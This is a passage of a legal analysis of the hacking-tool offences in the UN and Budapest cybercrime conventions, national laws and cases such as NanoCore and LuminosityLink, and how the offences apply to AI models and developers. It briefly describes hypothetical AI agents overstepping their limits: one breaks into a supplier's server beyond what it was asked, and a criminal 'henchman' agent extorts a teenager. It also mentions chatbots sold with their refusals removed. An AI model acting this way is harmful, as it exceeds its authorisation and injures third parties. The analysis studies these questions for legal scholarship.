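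The word "solely" sets a strict standard. Many companies pay people who report flaws to them, and a researcher may also hope for a conference talk or a better job. A strict official could say that such a person did not act solely to improve security.

The provision also covers only products, services and customers "located within the territory of the State Party", although researchers often find flaws in systems abroad. It is further limited to those of "service providers", which Article 2 defines as organisations that let users communicate through computer systems or that handle data for such services. A company that makes cars or voting machines does not obviously fit that definition.

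Several states proposed the provision, which entered the draft in February 2024, according to the chair's *Explanatory notes on the Updated draft text of the convention* (UN Ad Hoc Committee, 2024). Other states objected, so by July the draft also limited it to what domestic law permits. The final text adds that domestic law may set conditions. The notes describe the activities the provision recognises as "authorized penetration testing and vulnerability reporting". Authorised testers were already outside the offences, so the provision adds least for researchers without authorisation, who most need protection. It may still be useful politically, since campaigners can point out that the treaty calls researchers' work a contribution.

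### The researchers' campaign

The best-known protest was a letter that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, sent to the negotiators in February 2024 on behalf of 124 signatories. They included the security writer Bruce Schneier and Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling security flaws. HackerOne, which connects organisations with hackers who report flaws to them, also signed, as did three of its founders.

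The signatories argued that asking for permission first is often impractical, because researchers do not know what they will find. They also argued that the exemption in the tool offence is circular, because it depends on the articles on access, interception and interference, and will not protect security testing if those articles do not. They conceded that the draft closely mirrored the Budapest Convention, but argued that a new treaty should learn from the years since 2001, when researchers had faced serious consequences for reporting flaws responsibly and several countries had begun to protect them.

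The table compares their main requests with the final text.

| Request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Exempt good-faith research explicitly | No exemption, only the recognition in Article 53 |
| Require malicious intent for access, interception and interference | "Dishonest or criminal intent" is optional for access and interception, and absent for interference |
| Punish access only if it bypasses an effective security measure | Bypassing a security measure is an optional condition, and "effective" does not appear |
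| Stop basing illegal access on the term "without right" | The term stays |
| Require serious harm for both kinds of interference | Optional for data; for systems, "serious hindering" is part of the offence |
| Delete draft Article 17, on crimes under other treaties | Delegates rewrote it as Article 4, which states that it creates no offences under the convention |

The campaign came late, because every paragraph of the article on tools was already marked as provisionally agreed in the draft of 6 February 2024. The signatories also had little chance of changing the term "without right", because in 2023 the chair had counted 49 states in favour of it and two against.

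EFF (2024) complained in June that delegates had acted on none of its recommendations, and described several past cases to show the danger. In 2008 Boston's transit authority sued three students who planned to give a talk on flaws in the subway's fare system. In 2015 Argentina prosecuted a software developer, Joaquín Sorianello, for demonstrating a flaw in election systems, although the government accepted that he had not meant any harm. These cases show that broad computer-crime laws can be used against people who expose flaws. As EFF describes them, though, none involved a charge of making or possessing a hacking tool, so they are more relevant to Article 7 than to Article 11.

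The protests continued as the treaty neared adoption. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit whose chief executive had signed the letter, asked that good-faith work be exempt and that the offences require criminal intent and harm. In CyberScoop's *The UN cybercrime convention threatens security research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, argued that the treaty did not distinguish criminals from ethical hackers who lack explicit permission. Cohen called Article 53 a positive step that fell far short of encouraging states to protect researchers by law.

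### Which criticisms fit the final text?

Defenders of the treaty reply that little in it is new. A Council of Europe presentation called it "a narrow criminal justice treaty" with core concepts copied from the Budapest Convention. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) cites a Council of Europe analysis that found Articles 7 to 14 "more or less identical" to the Budapest text. It also notes that Article 11 excludes acts not done for the purpose of committing an offence. All the offences require intent, and states may narrow most of them.

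The circularity argument still holds despite this reply. The UN Convention copied the Budapest text, including its gap, as the signatories had pointed out. Requiring intent doesn't close the gap, because the hospital researcher intends to enter the servers and lacks only a dishonest motive. The right to narrow the offences helps only where a parliament uses it. Azerbaijan has added a condition to the offence of data interference, but that would not protect the hospital researcher, whose problem is illegal access.

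A tester who stays within the client's permission is not acting without right, and Article 11(2) names authorised testing as an example of what it exempts. Some critics therefore went too far in suggesting that the treaty endangers authorised testers as well. The CyberPeace Institute included penetration testers among the people at risk, and Cohen warned that prosecutors could misapply the article on data interference to penetration testing. A tester under investigation could still lose months of work and have a laptop seized, but a clearer treaty would only partly reduce this risk of wrongful enforcement.

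EFF is technically correct that Article 10 lacks a serious-harm requirement, but EFF gives too little weight to the word "serious", which already excludes minor disruption. Its stronger objection is that the article offers no defence based on good motives to a researcher who deliberately overloads a stranger's server just to show that it can be done.

The final text of the UN Convention's Article 13, on fraud, requires a loss of property and a fraudulent or dishonest intent to gain money or other property. A researcher who sends staff a fake e-mail only to count how many click on it therefore commits no fraud under the article. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo also report a worry that it could cover such tests, because it includes deceiving people into doing something they would not otherwise do. They contrast it with the Budapest article, which requires a loss of property, but the final UN article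 does too.

Two American defence lawyers, Andrew Adams and Daniel Podair, objected to the words "or criminal intent" in Article 7, which depart from the Budapest Convention's text. According to Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, the lawyers feared that the change could help governments target journalists and dissidents. The words do weaken an optional safeguard, but both conventions let a government that wants a broad offence leave the safeguard out.

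Other complaints applied only to earlier drafts. The signatories criticised drafts that did not mention researchers, and the final text does mention them, although to little effect. In June 2024 EFF also pointed out that delegates had not yet agreed on the optional conditions for access and interception, so these could still have been dropped, but the final text includes them.

The UN offences are about as risky for researchers as the Budapest ones, but more countries may apply them. States from outside the Council of Europe usually need an invitation to join the Budapest Convention, which comes only after a review of their laws, while any UN member can join the new treaty. Cohen expected the greatest harm in countries with less developed computer-crime laws, because these countries might copy the treaty's wording without adding protections. Cohen suggested that the United States make some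 of its aid for digital projects depend on recipients promising not to prosecute good-faith researchers.

In December 2025 the Council of Europe said it was essential that states implement the UN Convention consistently with the Budapest Convention. Consistent implementation would encourage courts to require direct intent, which would protect people who publish exploits without wanting anyone to break in. It would not help the hospital researcher, because the Budapest exemption has the same gap.

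## How have national laws and courts applied the tool offence?

National parliaments have implemented the same treaty article in different ways. Germany kept the requirement that a program be made for crime but accepts a weaker form of intent. Britain has no such requirement, so its offence can cover any program, and a supplier commits it if they believe that criminal use is likely. The United States has no general tool offence, and its prosecutors usually charge the author of a hacking tool as an accomplice of the people who used it.

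| Law | Must the program be made for crime? | State of mind about the criminal use | Is keeping a tool enough? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Yes, "primarily" | Direct intent | Yes, with that intent | Left to states |
| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | Yes, "primarily" | Direct intent | No | At least two years |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Yes | Expecting it and accepting it | No, but obtaining one is | Two years |
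| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | No | Intent or, for suppliers, belief that it is likely | No, but obtaining one with intent is | Two years |
| US federal law | Only for interception devices | Usually intent to further the crime | Only for interception devices | Five years for conspiracy |

### Germany and the meaning of "purpose"

Germany added section 202c to its Criminal Code in August 2007, partly to carry out the Budapest Convention. The section punishes people who make, obtain, sell or distribute programs "whose purpose" is to illegally spy on or intercept data, if they do so to prepare for such an offence. Other provisions extend it to tools for altering data and sabotaging computers.

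The German text left out the word "primarily", and the government added to the confusion by first stating that it was enough for crime to be one of a program's purposes. After the chamber representing Germany's states objected, the government replied that dual-use tools fell outside the section. The parliament's legal committee then recorded that courts should read "purpose" in line with Article 6.

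Three people still thought they were at risk and complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a company whose penetration testers used ordinary analysis tools as well as malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another, a computer science professor in Berlin, gave students security tools and had heard that a few misused them. The third used Linux with the port scanner nmap installed. In BVerfG (2009), the court declined to take up the complaints because section 202c did not apply to anything the three had described.

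The court distinguished purpose from suitability, because a program can be suitable for crime without anyone having intended that use. Other sections of the Criminal Code, such as the one on counterfeiting equipment, refer to suitability, so parliament could have used that word here too. The court concluded that punishing people because a program is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime would violate the constitutional rule that criminal courts may not go beyond the wording of a statute.

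The judges decided that the developer's purpose counts, because "designed or adapted" in Article 6 refers to how a program is made. But they also required the developer's intention to be visible, either in the program itself or in sales methods and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Their test is close to the most natural reading of "primarily" in the treaty.

The professor and the Linux user were therefore safe, since they had shown only that their programs could be misused. The court accepted that the manager's malware might well meet the test, because it came from hacker forums and because of how its makers distributed it. But the manager wanted it only for tests that clients had ordered, and so was not preparing a crime, even if other visitors to the forums were planning crimes. The court suggested reducing the remaining risk by documenting the testing procedure and the client's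 permission.

On intent, the court worked with the prevailing view among German scholars that *dolus eventualis* is enough, meaning that the person expects the criminal use and accepts it. This is easier to prove than the direct intent in the Budapest commentary. The court warned that someone who puts such a program on the open internet, where they can no longer track who obtains it, may well meet this standard.

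The warning applies only to programs made for crime. In Germany, a tester who writes a password-recovery program for clients can safely post it online, because the program falls outside the section. But reposting a criminal gang's break-in tool for colleagues to study is a real risk.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that nobody can assign a program a single purpose, because the purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses it. The court considered what the maker did as well as the code, which partly resolves this objection. This approach works less well for an exploit with no known author and no advertising, since a judge then has only the program to examine. The court left such details to the criminal courts.

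### The European Union's minimum

In 2013 the European Union adopted Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems, which binds every member state except Denmark. Article 7 repeats most of the Budapest Convention's wording, including "primarily", but it covers only programs and access data and doesn't require states to punish possession. States may also leave minor cases out of the offence.

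The directive's preamble is clearer about intent than the Budapest text. It says that a tool "particularly suitable" for an attack may have a legitimate origin, and it requires direct intent that someone use the tool for an offence.

Because the directive sets a minimum, Germany may keep its lower standard of intent. But it had to raise its maximum sentence from one year to two in 2015.

### Britain and the "likely" standard

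Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act applies to any "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form. The official text, in *Computer misuse offences*, sets out three offences:

- making, adapting, supplying or offering an article, intending that someone use it to commit or assist a computer crime;
- supplying or offering an article, "believing that it is likely" that someone will use it that way;
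- obtaining an article in order to use it for a computer crime, or to supply it for one.

Section 3A, as Parliament created it in 2006, punished obtaining a tool only if the person planned to pass it on, as the original wording in *Part 5 Miscellaneous* of the Police and Justice Act shows. Parliament later added obtaining a tool for one's own use. Because section 3A also has no design test, a thief who downloads a tester's password-recovery program to use in a break-in commits the tool offence in Britain, though not under the treaties.

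For security professionals, the most worrying offence is supplying a tool while believing that it is likely to be misused. A supplier can commit this offence even while hoping that nobody misuses the tool, and the section contains no exemption for authorised testing.

The Act does not define "likely", and the offence's reach also depends on whether "article" means a program or the copy that a particular person receives. Suppose 10,000 people download a free security tool and one in a hundred is a thief. Someone will almost certainly use the program in a crime, but any particular copy will probably not be used in one. The developer of nearly every popular security tool therefore risks breaking the law if "article" means the program, but few do if it means the copy.

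Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, narrows the offence without settling that point. The supplier must have believed that misuse was likely, and suspicion is not enough. Prosecutors should consider what the program does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Sending it to a closed list of vetted security professionals counts in the supplier's favour compared with posting it openly. The guidance also sets five questions for judging likelihood:

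- Did the developer make it "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing a computer crime?
- Is it available commercially on a wide scale, through legitimate channels?
- Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a substantial installation base?
- How did its use in the crime compare with its original purpose?

Established products do better on three of the questions. A port scanner that administrators have run for decades passes easily, but an exploit that a tester finished yesterday has no installation base or sales channel, even if its author is honest. The question about the developer's purpose is also muddled, because a program can be made primarily for crime without being made solely for it.

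In the case of the mail-server exploit, a German prosecutor therefore has to show that its author made it for use in crime, while a British prosecutor can start from how the tester distributed it and whom the tester expected to receive it. Sending it to a colleague on the same contract is safe in both countries, but posting it while thousands of servers lack the fix is riskier in Britain than in Germany.

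The British offence can be one charge among several. Lewys Martin pleaded guilty to the section 3A offence and to attacking the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and the Kent police, and the Court of Appeal upheld his two-year sentence in 2013. Cases like this do little to clarify how the law treats an honest supplier, because prosecutors could prove the attacks themselves.

### How American prosecutors manage without a tool offence

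American prosecutors mostly rely on the general rules on conspiracy and on aiding and abetting. A conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people to commit an offence, and an act by one of them to advance it. Aiding and abetting requires help with a crime. In David Bukoski's plea agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice stated that the defendant must have acted before the crime was complete and "with the knowledge and intention of helping" someone commit it.

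The closest American equivalent to the treaty offence is an older law against wiretapping equipment, section 2512 of the federal criminal code. It forbids making, possessing, selling or advertising a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The accused need only know, or have reason to know, this about the design. Prosecutors have applied the section to software. The *Marcus Hutchins plea agreement* (2019) includes a charge under it in a case about Kronos, a program for stealing bank logins. Hutchins, a security researcher who had helped to stop the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, pleaded guilty to two counts.

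Separate provisions cover trafficking in passwords, but a gap remains. A thief who writes an exploit alone and keeps it on a laptop has not conspired with or helped anyone, so prosecutors would have to prove an attempted break-in, which requires a substantial step towards it. Under Article 6, by contrast, possession with criminal intent is enough.

### Taylor Huddleston and NanoCore

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, began writing NanoCore in late 2012 and announced it in January 2013 on HackForums, a large website with discussion boards on subjects such as "Beginner Hacking". NanoCore was a remote administration tool, which lets someone operate a computer from a distance. Its user could watch the other computer's screen, open files, record keystrokes, collect stored passwords and turn on the webcam.

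The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One* noted that commercial products such as GoToMyPC had some of the same functions as Huddleston's $25 program. Huddleston told the reporter that he had hoped to sell it to school administrators, support firms and parents. He warned buyers on the forum not to use it illegally, and objected when they called infected computers "slaves". When he caught customers hacking, he disabled their copies. He also removed the password and keystroke functions, and one buyer complained that nobody wanted such a tool "with the main features taken out".

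Experts who examined the program could not tell from the code what it was for. Anthony Kasza, a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found Huddleston's explanation plausible but said that people who write such tools often give the same one. Kasza added that the tools' features "are not inherently malicious or benign".

Prosecutors therefore had to look elsewhere for evidence of intent. The indictment named HackForums eight times. It also covered Net Seal, Huddleston's licensing program, which other developers used to control who could run their software. One of them was Zachary Shames, a student who sold a program that secretly recorded keystrokes. According to extracts published by KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, Huddleston received more than 25,000 payments from Net Seal customers, at least a thousand of them from Shames. About 3,000 people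 used Shames's program to get into more than 16,000 computers.

This evidence made Huddleston's warnings less convincing. Allison Nixon, of the security company Flashpoint, pointed out that Net Seal's ability to revoke licences also protected sellers from piracy and cancelled payments, so it did not show that Huddleston wanted to stop crime. Nixon thought he had a financial incentive "to play ignorant" because the business would have made far less money on a forum without criminals.

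Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017. In the plea, which KrebsOnSecurity (2018) quotes, he admitted direct intent by accepting that he had "acted with the purpose of furthering these unauthorized computer intrusions". In February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison and two years of supervised release for aiding and abetting computer intrusions.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia reported that users had infected or tried to infect over 100,000 computers with NanoCore (*Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware*, 2018). The U.S. Department of Justice put the number at tens of thousands (*Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware*, 2018).

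Krebs concluded that where someone sells a program reveals a lot about what they think of it. That seems right, but Huddleston pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed his choice of forum against his warnings and the copies he disabled. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Daily Beast that criminal liability for dual-use technology usually requires "a pretty clear intent to promote the criminal use", but Huddleston's case did not test how clear that intent must be.

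The warnings might have counted against him in Britain. A supplier who repeatedly tells customers to stop hacking plainly believes that some of them will keep hacking, and section 3A(2) requires little more.

### Clearer cases

The record is much clearer in the case of Colton Grubbs, who wrote a similar program called LuminosityLink. Like Huddleston, Grubbs claimed that the product was for system administrators, but in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Plea Agreement* (2018), he admitted facts that contradict this. He sold more than 6,000 copies at $39.99 each through his own website and a HackForums section for hacking tools. The advertising emphasised that a buyer could install LuminosityLink without any notification appearing, stop security software from removing it, and use a victim's computer to generate digital currency.

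Grubbs also answered customers' private questions about how to control other people's computers undetected, and recruited at least nineteen volunteers to help with support. When he learned that the FBI was about to search his apartment, he hid his laptop in his roommate's car and removed the hard drives from his desktop. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, concealing property from a search, and conspiracy to launder money.

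A jury convicted Oleg Koshkin, who ran a service that hid malware from antivirus programs, including the malware behind the Kelihos botnet. The blogger Dissent (2021) reported in *Russian National Sentenced for Providing Crypting Service for Kelihos Botnet* that he was sentenced to 48 months for conspiracy and computer fraud. The verdict shows that American law can punish someone who only helps to hide a tool. It is a weaker guide for a software author like Huddleston, because hiding known malware from antivirus software has fewer innocent uses than remote administration.

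### What protects good-faith researchers?

These defendants sold to criminals. A researcher who surveys hospitals' servers without permission has no criminal customers but can still be guilty of illegal access. Some governments now offer such researchers protection.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Belgium went further by changing its law, effective February 2023, and in 2024 it replaced those rules with a version that sets deadlines. In December 2025, Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025.

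| | United States | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Federal prosecutors should decline charges | Statutory exemption | Statutory exemption |
| Purpose | Solely to test, investigate or fix a flaw in good faith | No fraudulent intent or intent to harm | Solely to find flaws the researcher did not create, and improve security by disclosing them |
| Conduct | Designed to avoid harm to people | Only what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw | Only what is necessary; no disruption, data changes, malware, phishing or password theft |
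| Reporting | No deadline, but findings must serve mainly to improve security | Short notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Immediate notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre |
| Other conditions | No extortion | No publication without the centre's consent; prior written agreement for bodies such as the police and courts | No gain beyond normal pay; confidentiality; deletion of data within ten days of the fix; compliance with data-protection law |

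The American policy is the easiest for the hospital researcher to satisfy but gives the weakest protection. The CyberUp Campaign, a British group that wants a legal defence for researchers, points out in *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* that state prosecutors can still bring charges under their own laws and companies can still sue. The group does see some deterrent value in making federal prosecutors record their reasons for departing from the guidance.

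The Belgian and Portuguese exemptions are more reliable in court but require more paperwork, which matters for a survey of hundreds of hospitals. They may also remove the circularity in the tool offence, although Portugal's list of banned techniques makes this less certain for a researcher whose test program resembles malware.

Britain and Germany have moved more slowly. When the Crown Prosecution Service added public-interest factors to its guidance, such as the damage to the victim, CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* objected that they fell short of what a network of academics and lawyers had recommended. In December 2025 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as long as they meet certain safeguards, which the announcement did not specify. Campaigners had proposed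 that courts consider whether the benefit outweighed the harm, and whether the researcher acted proportionately, honestly and competently.

Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in November 2024 under which access would no longer count as unauthorised if the researcher intended to find a security flaw, intended to report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office, and went no further than necessary to find it. The governing coalition collapsed that month, before parliament could pass the draft. The coalition that took office in May 2025 promised legal certainty for security research but also wanted to prevent abuse.

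### What counts as evidence of purpose

Courts and prosecutors have used the kinds of evidence listed below. The last column shows what an AI system would usually see of each kind when a user asks it to write a tool.

| Evidence | Where it mattered | What an AI sees in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the program | British guidance, LuminosityLink | Most of them, since the request describes them |
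| Advertising and instructions | German decision, LuminosityLink | Only if the user asks for help writing them |
| Where the author offers it | NanoCore, LuminosityLink | Nothing, unless the user mentions it |
| Who can obtain it | British guidance, German decision | Nothing reliable |
| Messages with customers | LuminosityLink | Nothing, unless the user pastes them in |
| Payments and business partners | NanoCore, LuminosityLink | Nothing |
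| Response to misuse | NanoCore | Nothing, because it comes later |
| Established legitimate use | British guidance | Something for well-known tools, nothing for a new exploit |
| A client's permission | German decision | The user's word, or a document that may be forged |
| Hiding evidence from police | LuminosityLink | Nothing |

An AI therefore sees most of a program's features and little else. Kasza found NanoCore's features to be inconclusive evidence, and the German court ruled that a program's suitability for crime is not enough to convict anyone.

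## Could an AI model or its developer commit these offences?

An AI model cannot commit any of these offences, because criminal law applies to people and companies and a model is neither. A developer could commit them, but usually only if it wanted its users to break into systems. The user is the person most likely to be guilty. Neither article on hacking tools mentions AI, so these answers come from applying the elements of the tool offence one at a time.

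### Is the model itself a hacking tool?

A language model is a large file of numbers that separate software uses to calculate answers. The Council of Europe commentary defines a program as instructions that a computer can run to produce an intended result. The file alone hardly fits that definition, since it does nothing until the software runs it, but the file and the software together do. A program is also just one example of a "device", so a defendant would probably gain little by arguing that a model is only data.

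The primary-design test is a bigger obstacle for a prosecutor. Developers train general-purpose models to answer questions, draft letters and write all kinds of software. Such a model may write excellent exploits, but Germany's constitutional court distinguished a program's suitability for crime from its purpose. By the same reasoning, general-purpose models fall outside the tool offence, even if they get better at hacking because they have become better at programming.

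A model sold to criminals is different, as with WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised on hacking forums in 2023 as free of the usual restrictions. Such advertising is good evidence that a product is for crime, but the tool offence applies only if the crime is one of the four underlying offences. Fraud isn't one of them, as both treaties cover it in a separate article. The tool offence therefore doesn't cover a chatbot promoted mainly for writing fake invoices, but it probably covers one promoted for writing viruses, or e-mails that trick staff into revealing their passwords.

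The word "adapted" matters because the seller of a criminal chatbot may have started from somebody else's general-purpose model. Removing a model's refusals is weak evidence of a criminal purpose, because penetration testers also want a model that doesn't refuse them. Retraining a model on examples of attacks is stronger evidence but still inconclusive, since a security firm might do the same to build a testing product. A court would therefore have to consider how the maker offered the model and to whom, as it would for an exploit.

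Another possible objection from a seller, that a model only writes exploits and never breaks into anything, would probably fail. A kit for making viruses doesn't break into anything either, and the Budapest committee's note on botnets included programs that criminals use to create botnets.

### Who produces the code that a user asks for?

If the thief asks a chatbot for the mail-server exploit and the model writes it, the natural view is that the thief produced it, much as a forger produces banknotes although a press prints them. A prosecutor may not need to settle who produced the exploit, because the thief has also procured it for use and, in the UN Convention's terms, obtained it.

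The developer's role depends on how it provides the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, those servers send the finished exploit to the thief. This looks like distribution. It fits "making available" less well, because that phrase refers to placing a device online, and this exploit didn't exist until the thief asked for it. If the developer instead publishes the model for download, the thief can run it on a laptop, so the developer makes only the model available and never handles the exploit.

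Even a developer that sends the exploit from its own servers commits the offence only if it does so intentionally. It certainly intends its system to send answers, but its staff normally know nothing about a particular exchange. It is hard to argue that a company intentionally distributed an exploit that nobody there knew existed.

The exploit must also pass the primary-design test. The model has no legally recognised purpose of its own, so a court would presumably look at the user's. If so, the thief's exploit would count as designed for illegal access, but an identical one written for a tester would not. The saved conversation could be valuable evidence because it may record what the user said the program was for.

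### Is an explanation a device?

Many users ask for a written explanation, such as how the mail-server flaw works or what to try first. A computer cannot execute an explanation, so it is not a program, and calling it a "device" would stretch the word too far. The UN text, as published by the Council of the European Union, defines "electronic data" broadly enough to include a typed explanation, but the part of the tool offence about programs doesn't use that term.

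The other part covers passwords and "similar data by which" someone can access a system. A description of a flaw is not very similar to a password, because a reader has to turn it into something that works before it opens a system. A prosecutor might still argue that it qualifies, because a skilled reader can use it to get in. This part more clearly covers an answer that includes a working default password for the server, although the person supplying it must still intend a crime.

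Some answers that look like explanations come closer to the offence. Commands that a user can paste into a terminal are executable instructions, even when surrounded by prose. A list of links to sites offering malware could also count, since linking to malware is a form of making it available.

Whether a model answers in words or code is a poor guide to how dangerous the answer is, because a user can paste a precise explanation into another model and ask it to write the program.

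### Whose intent counts?

A thief intends both to obtain an exploit and to break in with it. An AI developer normally does not intend the break-in. It knows that some of its customers are criminals, but that knowledge is not direct intent. A developer runs more risk in Britain, where believing that criminal use is likely can be enough. Someone who sold a criminal chatbot and coached customers through break-ins, as Colton Grubbs did for buyers of his hacking tool LuminosityLink, would struggle to deny intent in any country.

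The model's own intent doesn't count at present. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, note that AI systems, unlike corporations, are not legal actors that can have rights and duties. They add that legal concepts developed for humans, such as intent, may not suit AI.

Some legal scholars think courts could nevertheless assess an AI system's intentions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an intention is arguably a plan or disposition to pursue some end, which a system might have without feeling anything. Courts already infer people's intentions from outward evidence. For an AI system, that evidence could include the user's instructions, the developer's training methods and the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. The article acknowledges that this written reasoning may not accurately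 show how a model reached its answer.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest ignoring mental states and looking only at the act. Their example is a law against making false written statements to obtain property, which an AI system obeys if it never makes such statements. This works because the statement does harm whatever its author was thinking. It would work badly for the tool offence, because criminals and testers both write exploits and differ mainly in intent, so a model that never wrote exploits would refuse every tester who asked for one.

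Under another version of their proposal, the test is whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. This would let the model help some testers, but it replaces the intent that the treaties require with foreseeability. It is closer to the British standard, and arguably stricter, because a British supplier must actually believe that criminal use is likely to be guilty.

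### Helping with someone else's crime

Article 11 of the Budapest Convention requires states to punish aiding or abetting, which covers help given in words, even if the helper supplies no tool. According to the Council of Europe commentary, the helper must be a person "who also intends that the crime be committed". In the commentary's example, an internet provider whose network carries malicious code is not liable if it lacks criminal intent, so it has no duty to monitor its traffic to avoid liability for aiding.

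An internet provider only passes on code that other people wrote, whereas an AI developer built the system that writes the code and can train it to behave differently. But the commentary excuses the provider for lack of criminal intent, and the same reason excuses the developer. On this reading, even a developer that is careless and never checks for misuse is not an accomplice.

Article 19 of the UN Convention requires states to punish intentional participation "in any capacity, such as that of an accomplice, assistant or instigator". It doesn't say that the participant must want the crime to happen, and no official commentary adds that requirement. Suppose an employee of an AI company reads a flagged conversation, realises that the user is about to break into a hospital's computers and steal its records, and lets the model keep helping. A country that treats knowing help as intentional participation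 could convict that employee. The Budapest commentary would require proof that the employee also wanted the crime to happen.

The UN article also lets states punish attempts at any of the treaty's offences, and preparation for them. A thief who asks a model for an exploit and gets a refusal could therefore be guilty of a crime in some countries, though the Budapest Convention doesn't require this.

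### When is the company liable?

Both treaties require liability for companies, which can be civil or administrative instead of criminal. Under Article 12 of the Budapest Convention, a company is liable if a director or someone else in a leading position commits an offence for its benefit while exercising their authority. It is also liable if a more junior employee or agent commits an offence for its benefit, within the scope of their authority, and the offence was made possible by a leading person's failure to supervise them. According to the commentary, what counts as reasonable supervision may depend on the type and size of the business and on established good practice.

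Suppose an engineer responsible for an AI company's filters switches them off for a large customer who plans to break into hospital computer systems. The engineer knows about the plan and wants it to succeed so that the customer will keep paying. The engineer is aiding illegal access. The company could also be liable if its managers never checked who was switching filters off, or why.

The company is not liable merely because a customer used its system for a crime, since according to the commentary only employees and agents act under a company's authority. "Agent" here means a person who acts for the company, not software that carries out tasks on its own, as in the AI industry. A country would have to go beyond the Budapest text to treat a model like a badly supervised employee.

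Article 18 of the UN Convention is less specific. It requires each state to make companies liable for participating in the offences, "consistent with" its legal principles, and doesn't mention leading persons or supervision. A state could therefore make a company liable for having poor safeguards overall, but the convention doesn't clearly require this.

### Writing an exploit and running it

An AI agent can both write an exploit and run it. If the thief tells an agent to enter the hospital's server and it does, the main offence is illegal access, which applies regardless of what the tool was primarily designed to do. The thief is responsible for the break-in, just as if they had used any other program. The table shows how the main offence changes with what the AI does.

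| What the AI does | Main offence | Who could be guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the flaw, and the user breaks in | Illegal access | The user, and anyone who helped and wanted the break-in |
| Writes an exploit that the user has not yet run | Tool offence | The user, if they intend a break-in |
| Enters a server on the user's orders, without the owner's permission | Illegal access | The user |
| Enters a server that nobody told it to enter | Usually none | Usually nobody, because no person intended it |

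The last case could happen in ordinary office work. A clerk asks an agent to find out which version of the mail software a supplier uses, and the agent exploits the flaw to get into the server and check. The agent has done what the article on illegal access describes, but the clerk didn't intend it to enter the server. Nobody has committed the offence unless national law counts accepting a foreseen risk as intention and the clerk foresaw this one. The same problem arises if a hospital authorises a test of ten machines and the tester's agent moves on to an eleventh.

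O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, think it would be unjust to hold a user fully responsible when an AI system uses criminal means to carry out an innocent command. The supplier might still be able to sue someone for damages, but criminal law based on intent is of little use in such cases.

A rule about running exploits is easier to write than a rule about creating them. A hospital decides whether to authorise a test, and developers can build an agent to request a list of approved machines and stay within it, though a user can still supply a false list. But when a user asks only for code, the agent may have no information about which machine is the target, and the tool offence depends on what the user intends to do with the program.

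### Why an AI might follow a law that binds nobody involved

The tool offence gives an ordinary developer little legal reason to refuse anything. Even if a country copied every article of both treaties into its law, none would make it a crime to answer a request that the developer could have refused. A developer that bases its model's refusals on the tool offence does so by choice, because neither the developer nor the model would be guilty of it.

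O'Keefe and other legal scholars argue that AI agents should be loyal to their users only within the law, and that the law should require developers to build them that way, at least for high-stakes uses. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so benefits the user and the risk seems worth taking. In one of their scenarios, set in 2028, a criminal group's agent searches a chat group for people who have made money from cryptocurrency and extorts $90,000 from a teenager.

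Part of their argument comes from the law on people who act for others, under which employees don't have to obey an illegal order and are personally liable if they do. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that this argument deliberately starts from established legal doctrine.

Without a similar limit on AI, someone whose staff would refuse to break into a competitor's server could give the job to an agent, which the threat of prison would not deter. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law could impose duties on agents without giving them rights. They compare an agent to a knife that could sense an imminent murder and retract its blade, and think it reasonable to require the knife to do so.

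The other part is about who chooses the limits. Developers are a small and unrepresentative group, and their choices can be unpopular. The article's example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Laws come from a public process, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

Kolt and colleagues describe a version that needs no new legislation, in which a developer can build a system to follow the rules that would apply if it were human, whether or not they legally apply to it. They regard the law as a minimum, to which developers can add other safeguards. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that it is reckless to wait for a way to make autonomous agents safe. Researchers once predicted that society would reject such agents until they were safe, but it hasn't.

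Treating the model as if it were human clearly rules out an agent entering the hospital's server without permission, because a person who did so would commit illegal access. The same approach is surprisingly permissive when a user only wants the exploit. A human programmer who writes one for a stranger, without caring what it is for, lacks direct intent and commits no tool offence, so a model held to the same standard could write it for almost anyone. For the tool offence to produce useful refusals, a developer would also have to treat the user's apparent intent as the model's own.

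### Objections to law-following AI

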